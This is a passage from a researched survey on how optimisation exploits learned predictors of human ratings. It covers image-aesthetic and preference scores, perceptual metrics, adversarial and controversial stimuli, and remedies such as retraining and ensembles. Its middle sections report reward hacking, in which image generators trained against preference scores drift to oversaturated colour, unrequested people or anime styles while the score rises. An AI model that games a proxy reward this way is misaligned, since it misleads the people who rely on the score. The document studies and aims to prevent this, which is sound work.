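|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
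| PickScore | 79.4% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | 82.6% | 64.7% | 70.1% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| Latent reward model | 82.1% | 75.0% | 71.5% |

HPSv2 does well on its own collection, but its accuracy falls by 18 percentage points on the newer one. The drop occurs without any search, only because the images and votes come from a different source.

### Evolving the prompt's tokens

One way to search against these scores is to keep the generator fixed and change its input. *Evolutionary Token-Level Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the vectors for the prompt's tokens (words and word fragments) instead of rewriting its text. The fitness is a weighted sum of the LAION aesthetic score and CLIPScore.

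The method beat the baselines on 36 prompts from Parti Prompts, a public collection that ranges from single words to long descriptions of invented scenes. The baselines included random search and Promptist, a system that rewrites prompts. The method improved fitness by as much as 23.93%. Its advantage over random search suggests that the gain came partly from selection, not merely from trying many inputs.

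This gain is in the quantity the algorithm maximised, so it shows that the search worked but not whether people prefer the images. The paper's abstract mentions no observers.

A gain in a weighted sum doesn't show how each score changed. Suppose the fitness is the average of the aesthetic score divided by 10 and the CLIPScore divided by 0.5. The first row below uses the average scores before optimisation from the earlier comparison of sep-CMA-ES with Adam. The other rows are invented results that would each raise the fitness by about 24%.

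| Case | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 5.75 | 0.278 | 0.57 |
| More beautiful, same fit | 8.46 | 0.278 | 0.70 |
| Same beauty, better fit | 5.75 | 0.413 | 0.70 |
| More beautiful, worse fit | 9.00 | 0.251 | 0.70 |

In the last case, the predicted fit to the prompt falls by about 10%, although fitness rises as much as in the other cases. The same happened in the aesthetics-only runs in the earlier comparison.

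Other searches of this kind have involved people. Toloka's *Best Stable Diffusion Prompts* describes a genetic search over keywords that used human annotators. Users knew that phrases such as "4k" or "trending on artstation" improved their images, but not which combinations worked best. Pereira Neto and colleagues also mention MetaPrompter, in which a genetic algorithm varies the prompt and the user judges the results. Its images converged on shared styles and became more attractive, but they fit the prompt only moderately well. A search judged by the user can still settle on a narrow style, but it can't raise its fitness by producing images the user dislikes.

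One check for exploitation is to score the images with predictors that the search did not use. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* steers a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, towards high LAION scores. Two other predictors, MUSIQ and NIMA, also gave the resulting images higher scores. Neither uses CLIP, so a quirk of CLIP's embeddings can't fully explain the gains. Stronger steering raised all three scores further but lowered precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. The three predictors could also share a bias, for example towards strong colour.

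### Training the generator on a score

The second way to search changes the generator itself. Reinforcement learning treats the predicted rating as a reward and repeatedly adjusts the generator to earn more of it. In a common version, the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, say 32.
2. Generate a group of images for each prompt, say 18, from different random noise.
3. Score every image with the predictor.
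4. Compare each image with the others in its group by computing its advantage, $A_i = (f(x_i) - \bar f)/s$, where $\bar f$ and $s$ are the group's mean score and standard deviation.
5. Adjust the generator's weights slightly, so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
6. Return to step 1 with the adjusted generator.

Each update has only a small effect. Suppose that one in 1,000 images from the untrained generator has garish colour, that the predictor scores such images slightly higher than the rest, and that each update multiplies the odds of garish colour by 1.02.

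| Updates | Share of images with garish colour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 350 | 51% |
| 600 | 99.3% |

Someone who looks at a few dozen samples will probably not notice anything during the first hundred updates. By update 600, the generator produces almost nothing else. Real odds grow less steadily, but the example shows why many small updates amount to a search. The generator acts as the population, random noise supplies variation, and step 5 selects. A genetic algorithm usually evolves one image or prompt at a time, but this loop changes weights that every prompt shares, so a trick that earns reward on portraits can spread to landscapes.

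Step 4 can make the problem worse because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. Three images scoring 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 get the same advantages as three scoring 1, 4 and 7. When the images in a group are about equally good, tiny differences in the predictor's output decide which ones the update favours, even if those differences are errors.

Some methods use the predictor's gradient instead. In reward feedback learning (ReFL), the generator removes most of the noise as usual. The program then scores an estimate of the finished image and computes how to change the generator's weights to raise the score. One hypothesis from earlier work is that gradient-based methods are more prone to exploitation because they follow the predictor's errors directly.

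### Which scores rose and which fell

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked other automatic scores during training. They ran about 3,000 updates on the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

One reward was HPS, the preference score. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, called ORM, came from a multimodal model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The table shows the main results for the smaller generator.

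| Reward | Other automatic scores | What the researchers saw in the images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Aesthetic score rose; object and prompt-match scores fell | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colour |
| Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score and the quality score DeQA fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | HPS, aesthetic score and DeQA fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

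Training on each reward raised that reward's own score. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 updates of the HPS run, because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The larger generator showed similar trends. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated.

PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, even HPS. HPS and PickScore both estimate which images people prefer, so PickScore would probably have risen too if training on HPS had made the images much more likeable. *Pref-GRPO* also found the saturated colour when it trained a generator against HPSv2.

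The researchers found other faults under every reward, which they call a universal failure of current rewards: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. But a generator can also make such mistakes before reward training, so their presence afterwards doesn't show that the training caused them. The researchers' own artefact detector showed no meaningful improvement during training with any of the existing rewards. That fits the weaker claim that the rewards did little to discourage these mistakes.

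Scores from a model judge complicate the picture further. GPT-4o rated the images for realism and beauty on a benchmark called WISE, with these averages:

| Generator | Realism: before, after HPS training | Beauty: before, after HPS training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.355, 0.452 | 0.379, 0.612 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.547, 0.475 | 0.553, 0.653 |

GPT-4o rated the larger generator's images as more beautiful but less realistic after HPS training, which matches what the researchers saw. The smaller generator's images improved on both ratings, perhaps because they started with so many faults that raising HPS also removed some of them. The same reward may therefore produce real improvement in a weak generator and exploitation in a stronger one, although GPT-4o's ratings can't establish either.

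The study used human judgments to evaluate the predictors, not the trained generators. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of generated images in which people had judged that one image contained artefacts and the other did not. They counted how often each score was higher for the clean image.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
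| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS performed at about chance level, although HPSv2 picks the preferred image in 83% of pairs from its own collection. The aesthetic score and MANIQA favoured the flawed image more often than chance would explain. ImageReward did best, although it had the lowest average accuracy in the earlier table of preference scores. A predictor's agreement with ordinary votes is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects artefacts, and a search can exploit the artefacts it misses.

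People labelled these images for artefacts rather than saying which they preferred. They might still prefer a striking picture with a bent racket to a dull one without that flaw. Hong and colleagues report no observer ratings of the trained generators' images. The oversaturated images are likely exploiting stimuli by the definition used here, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Unrequested people and a drift towards animation

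Most modern generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. HPS and similar predictors take pixels as input. Liu and colleagues built a latent reward model, which scores the latent without decoding it. The model adds noise to the latent, passes it through layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, and converts the result into a score. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3. Using it in ReFL cut peak memory by 51% compared with HPSv3, but it may miss faults that appear only in the pixels.

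The researchers kept PickScore out of the training and tracked it to check for exploitation. In a ReFL run of 150 updates, PickScore rose together with the latent reward, and they saw no obvious sign of exploitation. They also ran a longer experiment with the reinforcement-learning loop, using 32 prompts and 18 images per prompt, which meant 576 scored images per update and about 449,000 by update 780. PickScore rose with the reward at first, but later stalled or fell while the reward levelled off or fluctuated.

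By update 780, the researchers could see two kinds of failure. The generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it tended to produce anime or illustrations when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic or photographic image. The researchers identified these failures by inspecting the images themselves, and they illustrate each with selected examples. They do not report how often either failure occurred, or any ratings by observers.

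The latent reward model tended to score images with people in them more highly, which would explain the added figures. The training method may also have contributed. To save time, it adjusted only the generator's first three noise-removal steps. These steps largely settle an image's layout, so the search could add a figure or change the style more easily than add fine speckle.

In both failures, the predictor may have been right about the image's beauty and wrong about its fit to the prompt, so neither is necessarily an exploit of predicted beauty. The people who voted in HPDv3 may have liked pictures of people, and observers who never see the prompt might prefer the version with the extra figure. Liu and colleagues report a general bias of this kind, in which attractive images with small departures from the prompt score higher than plainer images that follow it exactly. A laboratory could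 test this by showing two groups of observers the same scene with and without the added person, and giving only one group the prompt.

The drift towards animation also reduces variety, which a predictor that scores one image at a time can't measure. If the prompt doesn't specify a style, an illustration is a legitimate answer, and people might rate each one highly, but a user who gets an illustration every time never sees the other styles. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) measures variety separately, by averaging the LPIPS distance between images made from the same prompt. It also tracks ImageReward, which none of its methods optimise, to check whether the images still match their prompts.

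PickScore is an imperfect check on the latent reward model because both were trained on people's votes on generated images. If both give illustrations higher scores, PickScore will keep rising as the images begin to drift toward illustration. Its later stall is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than its early rise is of improvement.

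## What exploiting stimuli reveal about a predictor as a model of perception

A rating predictor can be a tool that saves the cost of observers, or a scientific model of how people arrive at their ratings. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, draw this distinction for neural networks in vision science. They describe a tool as a means to an end and a model as a concrete instance of a theory. For someone who needs only a tool, an exploiting stimulus is a practical problem. For someone who proposes a theory of perception, it is evidence against the theory, by this argument:

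1. A correct model of a judgement predicts that judgement for any stimulus people can judge.
2. A search has found a stimulus with a high predicted rating that observers rate low.
3. So the predictor is not a correct model of the judgement, at least for that stimulus.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge.

### Challenges to the premises

Observers may have rated the stimulus low for reasons unrelated to the predictor, for example because they were asked a different question than in the training session or saw the stimulus alongside stronger patterns. A careful test can largely rule these out.

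The claim that a correct model covers any stimulus is harder to defend. The usual formula for how far a spring stretches fails once the spring is stretched out of shape, but engineers still use it below that point. A predictor can have a limited scope too, but the laboratory has to state it before the search and in terms of the stimulus, such as "contrasts up to 0.5". If the laboratory sets the limit afterwards to exclude the failures, no result could count against the predictor.

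Another objection, that observers will never meet such stimuli, is reasonable if the predictor only sorts photographs, because no camera produces a field of coloured speckle. It fails when the predictor guides a search, because the search itself produces the speckle.

Unusual images can be informative even to a theorist who cares only about ordinary ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would agree with people on ordinary photographs, so only unusual images would reveal that it relies on these traces.

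A predictor that fails on some stimuli may have the right mechanism for others. EIGen's creators claim roughly this when they argue that their network's mechanism and that of human vision overlap only partly. The claim is easiest to check when the predictor has identifiable parts. The click that inflated PESQ scores worked through the step that equalises loudness, so it is weak evidence about PESQ's model of hearing, which comes later. Neural networks rarely allow such a diagnosis. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that the available methods for looking inside networks do not yet explain the functions the networks have learnt. The claim that a network has the right mechanism and fails only at the edges of its domain therefore needs evidence for the mechanism beyond a good fit to ratings.

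### Features or readout

A network usually computes a list of features from the stimulus and then converts them into a rating. This last step is the readout, and it may be the only part at fault. Suppose that a network detects how well the greys in a ring pattern are ordered, $o$, and how much speckle there is, $k$, both from 0 to 1. People respond only to the greys, but the readout uses both:

$$r = 1 + 6o, \qquad f = 1 + 2o + 4k$$

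If every training pattern has equal amounts of speckle and order in its greys, the predictor $f$ and the rating $r$ are identical on the training data. A pattern with full speckle and no order then gets $f = 5$ and $r = 1$. The features contain everything needed to predict the rating, so changing the two weights to 6 and 0 would make $f$ equal $r$ for every pattern. If the network had no feature for the order of the greys, no choice of weights would do this.

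To find out whether the fault is in the predictor's features or its readout, the laboratory can collect ratings for patterns in which the two features differ, refit only the readout, and search again. If new searches still find exploiting stimuli, the fault is probably in the features, although having too few new ratings could also explain the result. Gupta and colleagues did something roughly similar when they tried to protect AlexNet by retraining only its last layer. This helped so little that the problem was probably in the earlier layers.

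### Maximum differentiation

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed synthesising stimuli to test which of two predictors is better, since finding an error in one does not show this. They held model A's output fixed, synthesised one stimulus that maximised model B's output and another that minimised it, and showed the pair to observers. They then swapped the models' roles. They tried the method on models of contrast and of image quality.

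Holding one output fixed takes a small change to gradient ascent. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a version that starts from a photograph with added noise. At each step, the program computes the direction that changes the attacking measure fastest, removes the part of it that would also change the measure under attack, and moves the image along what is left. For two predictors $A$ and $B$, with $A$ held fixed, the direction is

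$$g = \nabla B - \frac{\nabla B \cdot \nabla A}{\|\nabla A\|^2}\,\nabla A$$

Suppose that the ring-pattern laboratory has two predictors of apparent motion, which depend on contrast $c$ and edge sharpness $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$A = 1 + 3c + 3s, \qquad B = 1 + 5c + s$$

$A$ and $B$ both predict a rating of 4 for a pattern with $c = s = 0.5$. The gradient of $B$ is (5, 1) and that of $A$ is (3, 3), so the formula gives $g = (2, -2)$. The program raises contrast and lowers sharpness by equal amounts, which keeps $A$ at 4 while $B$ rises. If the functions were curved, $A$ would drift slightly and the program would have to correct it. Following $g$ in both directions until a setting reaches its limit gives the first two patterns in the table. Swapping the roles of $A$ and $B$ gives the other two.

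| Held fixed | Contrast | Sharpness | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $A$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| $B$ | 0.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 4 |
| $B$ | 0.4 | 1 | 5.2 | 4 |

Forty observers look at each pair and pick the pattern that moves more. With $A$ fixed, 31 of them (78%, interval 62% to 88%) pick the pattern with the higher $B$. Predictor $A$ gave the two patterns the same rating, so it is wrong about them. With $B$ fixed, 22 (55%, interval 40% to 69%) pick the pattern with the higher $A$, which is consistent with no difference, as $B$ predicted. Under Wang and Simoncelli's rule, $B$ is the better model because people can tell its extreme stimuli apart more easily.

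$B$ did better in the comparison, but its prediction was still inaccurate. It predicted a gap of four points for the first pair, which should have made the choice almost unanimous, and the choice was not. The result also comes from a single starting pattern.

Duanmu and colleagues call the model under test the defender and the other model the attacker. They also describe a variant in which the program picks pairs from a large stock of existing images. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. did this for 16 quality models. They made 94,880 distorted images from 4,744 photographs and selected the pairs that best separated the models. Picking existing images is quicker than synthesizing new ones and keeps to realistic distortions, but it can't find a weakness that no image in the stock reveals.

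Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, apply the method to measures of how different two images look. They added noise to a photograph until its PSNR was 10 dB (a typical error of about 81 steps out of 255 per pixel). Keeping the PSNR fixed, they then searched for the image closest to the original according to each measure. For DISTS, which was fitted to people's judgements, the search produced an unrealistic picture with obvious artefacts. For their own measure, computed from a noise-removal network trained without ratings, it produced a clean-looking picture. They support this comparison with example images rather than a viewing test, and they designed the measure that did better, so the failure of DISTS is better established than the success of their own measure.

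### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues extended the idea from single scores to models that recognise objects. A controversial stimulus is one that two models classify in clearly different ways. If model A finds a 7 in an image and no 3, while model B finds a 3 and no 7, people's answers can't agree with both. The researchers measured how controversial an image $x$ is by

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\ 1 - p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

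where $p_A(7)$ is model A's probability that the image contains a 7. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.02 for a 3, and B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.15 for a 7, the score is 0.85. The minimum ensures that all four conditions hold at once, because a single weak one pulls the score down. Starting from random noise, the program raised the score by gradient ascent, and the researchers regarded a score of at least 0.75 as controversial enough.

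An attack on a single model assumes that the change to the image has not altered what people see, which is doubtful for large changes. A controversial image, on which models disagree, does not need this assumption, because at least one model must be wrong whatever people report.

For handwritten digits, the researchers compared nine models. They selected 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty observers judged how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image. Observers could give every digit a low probability, which avoided the pressure to guess in a forced-choice task.

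When both models in a pair were networks trained only to assign labels, the images were often meaningless to people, which counted against both models. One of these networks still detected digits in such patterns, even though its training had included images that were not digits. When the researchers paired a label-only network with a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, the controversial image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people saw the one the generative model had predicted. A generative model performed best overall, and a hybrid of the two approaches performed best on small photographs of objects. None of the models fully explained people's answers.

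The method searches only for stimuli on which two models disagree, so it can't reveal an error that both models share. The same limitation affects pairs of rating predictors.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used controversial stimuli on a much larger scale, with 864 participants. It compared six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, such as identifying people, recognising objects, reconstructing an image from a compressed code, or inferring a face's shape, texture, pose and lighting. None was trained on ratings. The researchers used the distance between a network's internal activations for two faces as its prediction of how different the faces would look.

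The researchers used computer-rendered faces seen from the front, rendered faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces from an image generator. For each kind, they made 12 random and 12 controversial sets of face pairs, and 12 people judged each set. Participants saw six pairs at a time and arranged them from most alike to most different. The researchers correlated this order with each network's ordering of the same pairs.

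No two networks differed significantly on random frontal faces, but on controversial faces two of the networks trained on rendered faces did clearly worse than the other four. The gap between the best networks and the highest score possible given how much people disagree was also wider on controversial faces, so even the best networks were further from human judgement than the results on random faces had suggested.

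Random sampling sometimes distinguished the models. With photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs beat all five others on random pairs. The same network had done worse than several others on random rendered faces in varied poses. Which model best matches human judgements therefore depends on the stimuli, even when they haven't been optimised.

The readout objection also applies to this study. For each network, the researchers used the layer that best predicted other participants' judgements, so they did not penalise a network for a badly chosen layer. But they did not fit weights to the features within that layer. A network may have lost because its distances gave too much weight to features that people ignore, and reweighting the features might change the ranking.

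### Model metamers

Some stimuli expose a fault that no readout can repair. Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a person if they look or sound the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks instead:

1. Run a network on a natural image or sound and record the activations $A$ at one stage.
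2. Start from white noise and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent to make $\|A - A'\| / \|A\|$ as small as possible.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's far better than those of random pairs do, and the network gives both the same label.
5. Ask people what they see or hear.

If two stimuli produce exactly the same activations at one stage, their activations also match at every later stage, because the later stages have no other input. Any readout from that stage onwards must therefore give the two stimuli the same rating.

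Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise the metamers rather than judge whether they were identical to the originals. People can notice differences that don't matter for recognition, so a network could fail the identity test even if it captured everything relevant to its task. But if a network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise things, people should recognise its metamers. For images, people chose among 16 categories. For sounds, they heard a two-second clip and picked the word in the middle of it from a list of 793.

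People could usually recognise metamers generated from a network's early stages, but those from late stages often seemed like complete noise, in both vision and hearing. The same happened with networks trained without labels, so the labels were not the cause. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network tested, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural stimuli.

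When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too. If all networks discarded the same information, they would recognise one another's metamers easily. Each network therefore seems to discard some information that other networks use, beyond what its task requires it to discard. This gives some support to checking the results of a search with a second, unrelated predictor.

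Metamers reveal the opposite fault to invisible attacks, one in which people see an enormous change that barely alters the network's activations. Feather and colleagues found that networks could improve on one of these tests without improving on the other.

Feather and colleagues tested versions of CLIP closely related to the network behind the LAION aesthetic score. If a search found noise with nearly the same CLIP embedding as a beautiful photograph, the noise would get nearly as high an aesthetic score, however the readout weighted the embedding. They asked people to recognise images and words, not to rate them, so the size of this problem for beauty scores is unknown. A network that passed their test could still be a poor model, because it could keep everything people need and also respond to things they ignore.

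### Can people be exploited too?

If small changes made by a search also mislead people, a predictor misled by them might be a better model of perception than it seems. But it is unclear what it means to mislead a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake. If it only had to make an output differ from human judgement, it would be impossible by definition to make one for humans.

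Observers' judgements are the standard for ratings of beauty or illusion strength, so observers can't be wrong in the way a predictor can. Object categories have a standard independent of observers' answers, because a photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever anyone says. The experiments on people therefore used categories.

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once, after giving the networks a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering masks, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture,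 and it changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes with the aligned changes than with the flipped ones, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, people had to label an aeroplane altered towards "dog" as either "cat" or "dog". They picked the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues say that people were generally not fooled when they had no time limit.

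Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. Their first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants as the 2018 study, so they are probably reporting the same data rather than a replication. They also gave 50 new people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the aligned changes still led to more errors (13.5% against 8.9%). They concede that the changes may simply have hidden parts of the picture that distinguish the two animals.

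Their later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph, say of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they were asked to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Their answers for the same pair depended on the question, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted image. Across all sizes of change, they chose the same version as the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

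With changes of two steps, people followed the alteration on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. If an observer either responds to the alteration or guesses at random on each trial, then people responded to it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Forced choice can reveal such a faint influence, but Dujmović and colleagues showed that it can also make agreement look greater than it is. People made few errors even at 16 steps when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name the object in a single image.

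Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Two quite different kinds of network produced image changes that influenced people, so a close resemblance to the brain's wiring can't be the main explanation. In a direct comparison, people preferred the images from the network that relied more on shape and whose changes followed object edges more closely.

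Networks trained to resist attacks produce much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks that had learnt to label training images correctly even after an attacker altered them. The researchers searched for image changes that would alter such a network's answer. People then saw the changed images for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal categories. At the largest strength tested, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same strength had almost no effect when they came from an ordinary network or from blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal.

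The square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 30 across 150,528 pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these networks, the typical change was about 0.08, or 20 steps out of 255, which is visible. People also needed changes about twice as strong as a similar network did for the same effect.

It is debatable whether these images fooled anyone. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect did not depend on rushing people. Perhaps the altered picture contains enough of a dog that "dog" is a reasonable answer. In terms of ratings, such a search would have raised $r$ as well as $f$.

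### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that nobody has found a proper adversarial example for people. Their definition requires that a tiny change can turn any correctly recognised picture into any other category chosen in advance. Pictures that were already ambiguous or difficult don't qualify, and neither do visual illusions, because illusions depend on particular arrangements of shapes, whereas an attack on a network can start from any photograph. In their example, a standard network classifies a picture of bananas as a crocodile after each pixel value changes by at most 1% of its range. They conjecture that no change that small could make a person see a crocodile. They also describe an experiment that could prove them wrong, in which people view the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

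Critics of the 2018 study object that it used related categories and flashed the pictures so briefly that people were right only about 75% of the time even without an attack. The two experiments from 2023 avoid some of these problems, but neither meets the full test.

| Work | Size of change, in steps out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32, or 40 when neither label was right | 63–71 ms, then masks | More errors between related categories |
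| Veerabadran and colleagues | up to 2 in the mildest condition | Unlimited | Chose the predicted image on 52% of trials |
| Gaziv and colleagues | typically about 20 | 200 ms | Chose the target category 60% of the time |
| Wichmann and Geirhos's test | at most 2.6 | At least 100–200 ms | Would have to see a crocodile |

Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes are within the limit, but they only biased people's choices in a comparison. Gaziv and colleagues got people to put nearly any starting picture in a chosen category, using changes far above the limit. These results are consistent with the conjecture.

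The conjecture is plausible, but the lack of a counterexample supports it less than it may seem to, because nobody has searched a person's responses as thoroughly as a network's. An attacker can compute a network's exact gradient thousands of times but can't get gradients from people, whose answers also vary and depend on what they saw before. Elsayed and colleagues consider it possible that people with unlimited time are vulnerable to changes that attacks on networks don't find. Wichmann and Geirhos themselves say that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

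### What each side can claim about learned proxies

Wichmann and Geirhos can fairly claim that the networks they reviewed do not recognise objects as people do. They describe how to build one set of images that people recognise easily and networks always get wrong, and another on which networks succeed and people do poorly. If people and networks used the same process, neither set should exist. They limit the conclusion to current networks, expect progress, and warn that the failure of a few networks can't prove that all will fail. They also insist that a model can predict excellently and explain poorly. Their case is therefore no reason to stop using a learned predictor on the kinds of stimuli where it works.

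Those who emphasise the sensitivities that networks and people share can argue that attacks on networks sometimes change features people also use, especially when the networks were trained to resist attacks. This overlap makes a failed predictor worth studying, because its errors may point to something real in human vision. But it doesn't make the predicted rating of an optimised stimulus trustworthy, because a predictor can be right about the direction of an effect and badly wrong about its size.

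A predictor can mislead a search even if it correctly predicts which changes raise a rating, because it can still be wrong about how much they raise it. Suppose that adding faint noise raises a pattern's predicted rating by 1.5 points and its true rating by 0.05, while reordering the pattern's greys raises both by 0.5. A search that can make only one of these changes will add the noise, although reordering the greys would raise the true rating ten times as much.

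## How to make a predictor harder to exploit

A laboratory can change the predictor, alter each stimulus before scoring it, limit the search, or have people do some of the scoring. None of these makes a predictor safe against every search. They differ widely in the resources they require, and researchers have tested only some of them with human observers.

### Retraining on the search's winners

The most direct remedy is to have observers rate the stimuli the search found, add those ratings to the training data, retrain the predictor and search again.

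In the contrast example, the true rating peaks at 4 when $c = 0.5$, but the predictor kept rising to 7 at $c = 1$. Suppose the laboratory has ratings at contrasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Observers now rate the search's winner, $c = 1$, and give it a 1. No straight line fits all seven ratings, so the laboratory fits a quadratic curve by least squares:

$$f(c) = 0.71 + 11.0\,c - 10.64\,c^2$$

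The last column of the table shows a more flexible predictor, which follows the old line up to $c = 0.9$ and then drops steeply to 1.

| Contrast | True rating | Old line | New curve | Flexible predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.55 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.98 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.07 | 1.0 |

A single extra rating has removed the exploit. The new curve peaks at $c = 0.52$, so the next search returns a pattern with a true rating of 3.9, almost the best possible. But the curve is about half a point too high around $c = 0.8$, and its prediction for the best pattern is now too low, whereas the old line predicted that rating exactly.

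The flexible predictor fits all seven ratings perfectly but does much worse. The next search returns $c = 0.9$, with a predicted rating of 6.4 and a true rating of 1.6. If each further round of ratings lowers the $c$ that the search returns by 0.1, the laboratory needs four more rounds to reach the best pattern. When a pattern has 12 adjustable numbers, the predictor's errors can reappear in far more places after each round.

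The laboratory collected 40,000 ratings for its 2,000 patterns. A round in which 20 observers rate 20 winners and 20 ordinary partners takes only 800, or 2% of that. But 20 winners are a tiny share of the training set, so the laboratory may have to give them extra weight.

Among image recognisers, retraining on evolved images helped AlexNet but not the digit-recognition network. Retraining can't help if the predictor's input lacks what observers respond to, such as crisp edges that disappear when the program shrinks the image.

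### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble is a set of predictors trained on the same ratings, for example from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where ratings are plentiful and to diverge elsewhere, so the search can maximise their average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$F(x) = \bar f(x) - k\,s(x)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the members' predictions, $s$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the size of the penalty.

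Suppose three members all predict 4 at $c = 0.5$, but predict 7, 5.5 and 4 at $c = 1$, where their mean is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5. With $k = 2$, $F$ is 2.5 at $c = 1$ and 4 at $c = 0.5$, so the search stays near the best pattern. With $k = 0.5$, $F$ is 4.75 at $c = 1$, so the search still goes there. The laboratory can't use the test data to choose $k$, because the members agree on those data. It needs ratings of patterns from earlier searches.

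If all the members share an error, the penalty is small where it would be most useful. With predictions of 7, 6.5 and 6 at $c = 1$, the standard deviation is only 0.5. Even with $k = 2$, $F$ is 5.5, and the search returns a pattern that people rate 1. This can happen in practice because networks with similar training often make the same mistakes, as they did in the experiments with fooling images. Members with different architectures, input sizes and training data are less likely to share errors, though they can all learn a bias from the same group of observers.

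An ensemble of ten predictors takes ten times as much compute to train and run as a single one. Penalizing disagreement among the predictors also steers the search away from good discoveries, since they will probably disagree about a strong illusion of a new kind too.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, each training step includes an attack on the current predictor. The program alters a training image to shift its predicted score, then adjusts the predictor to give the altered image the right rating.

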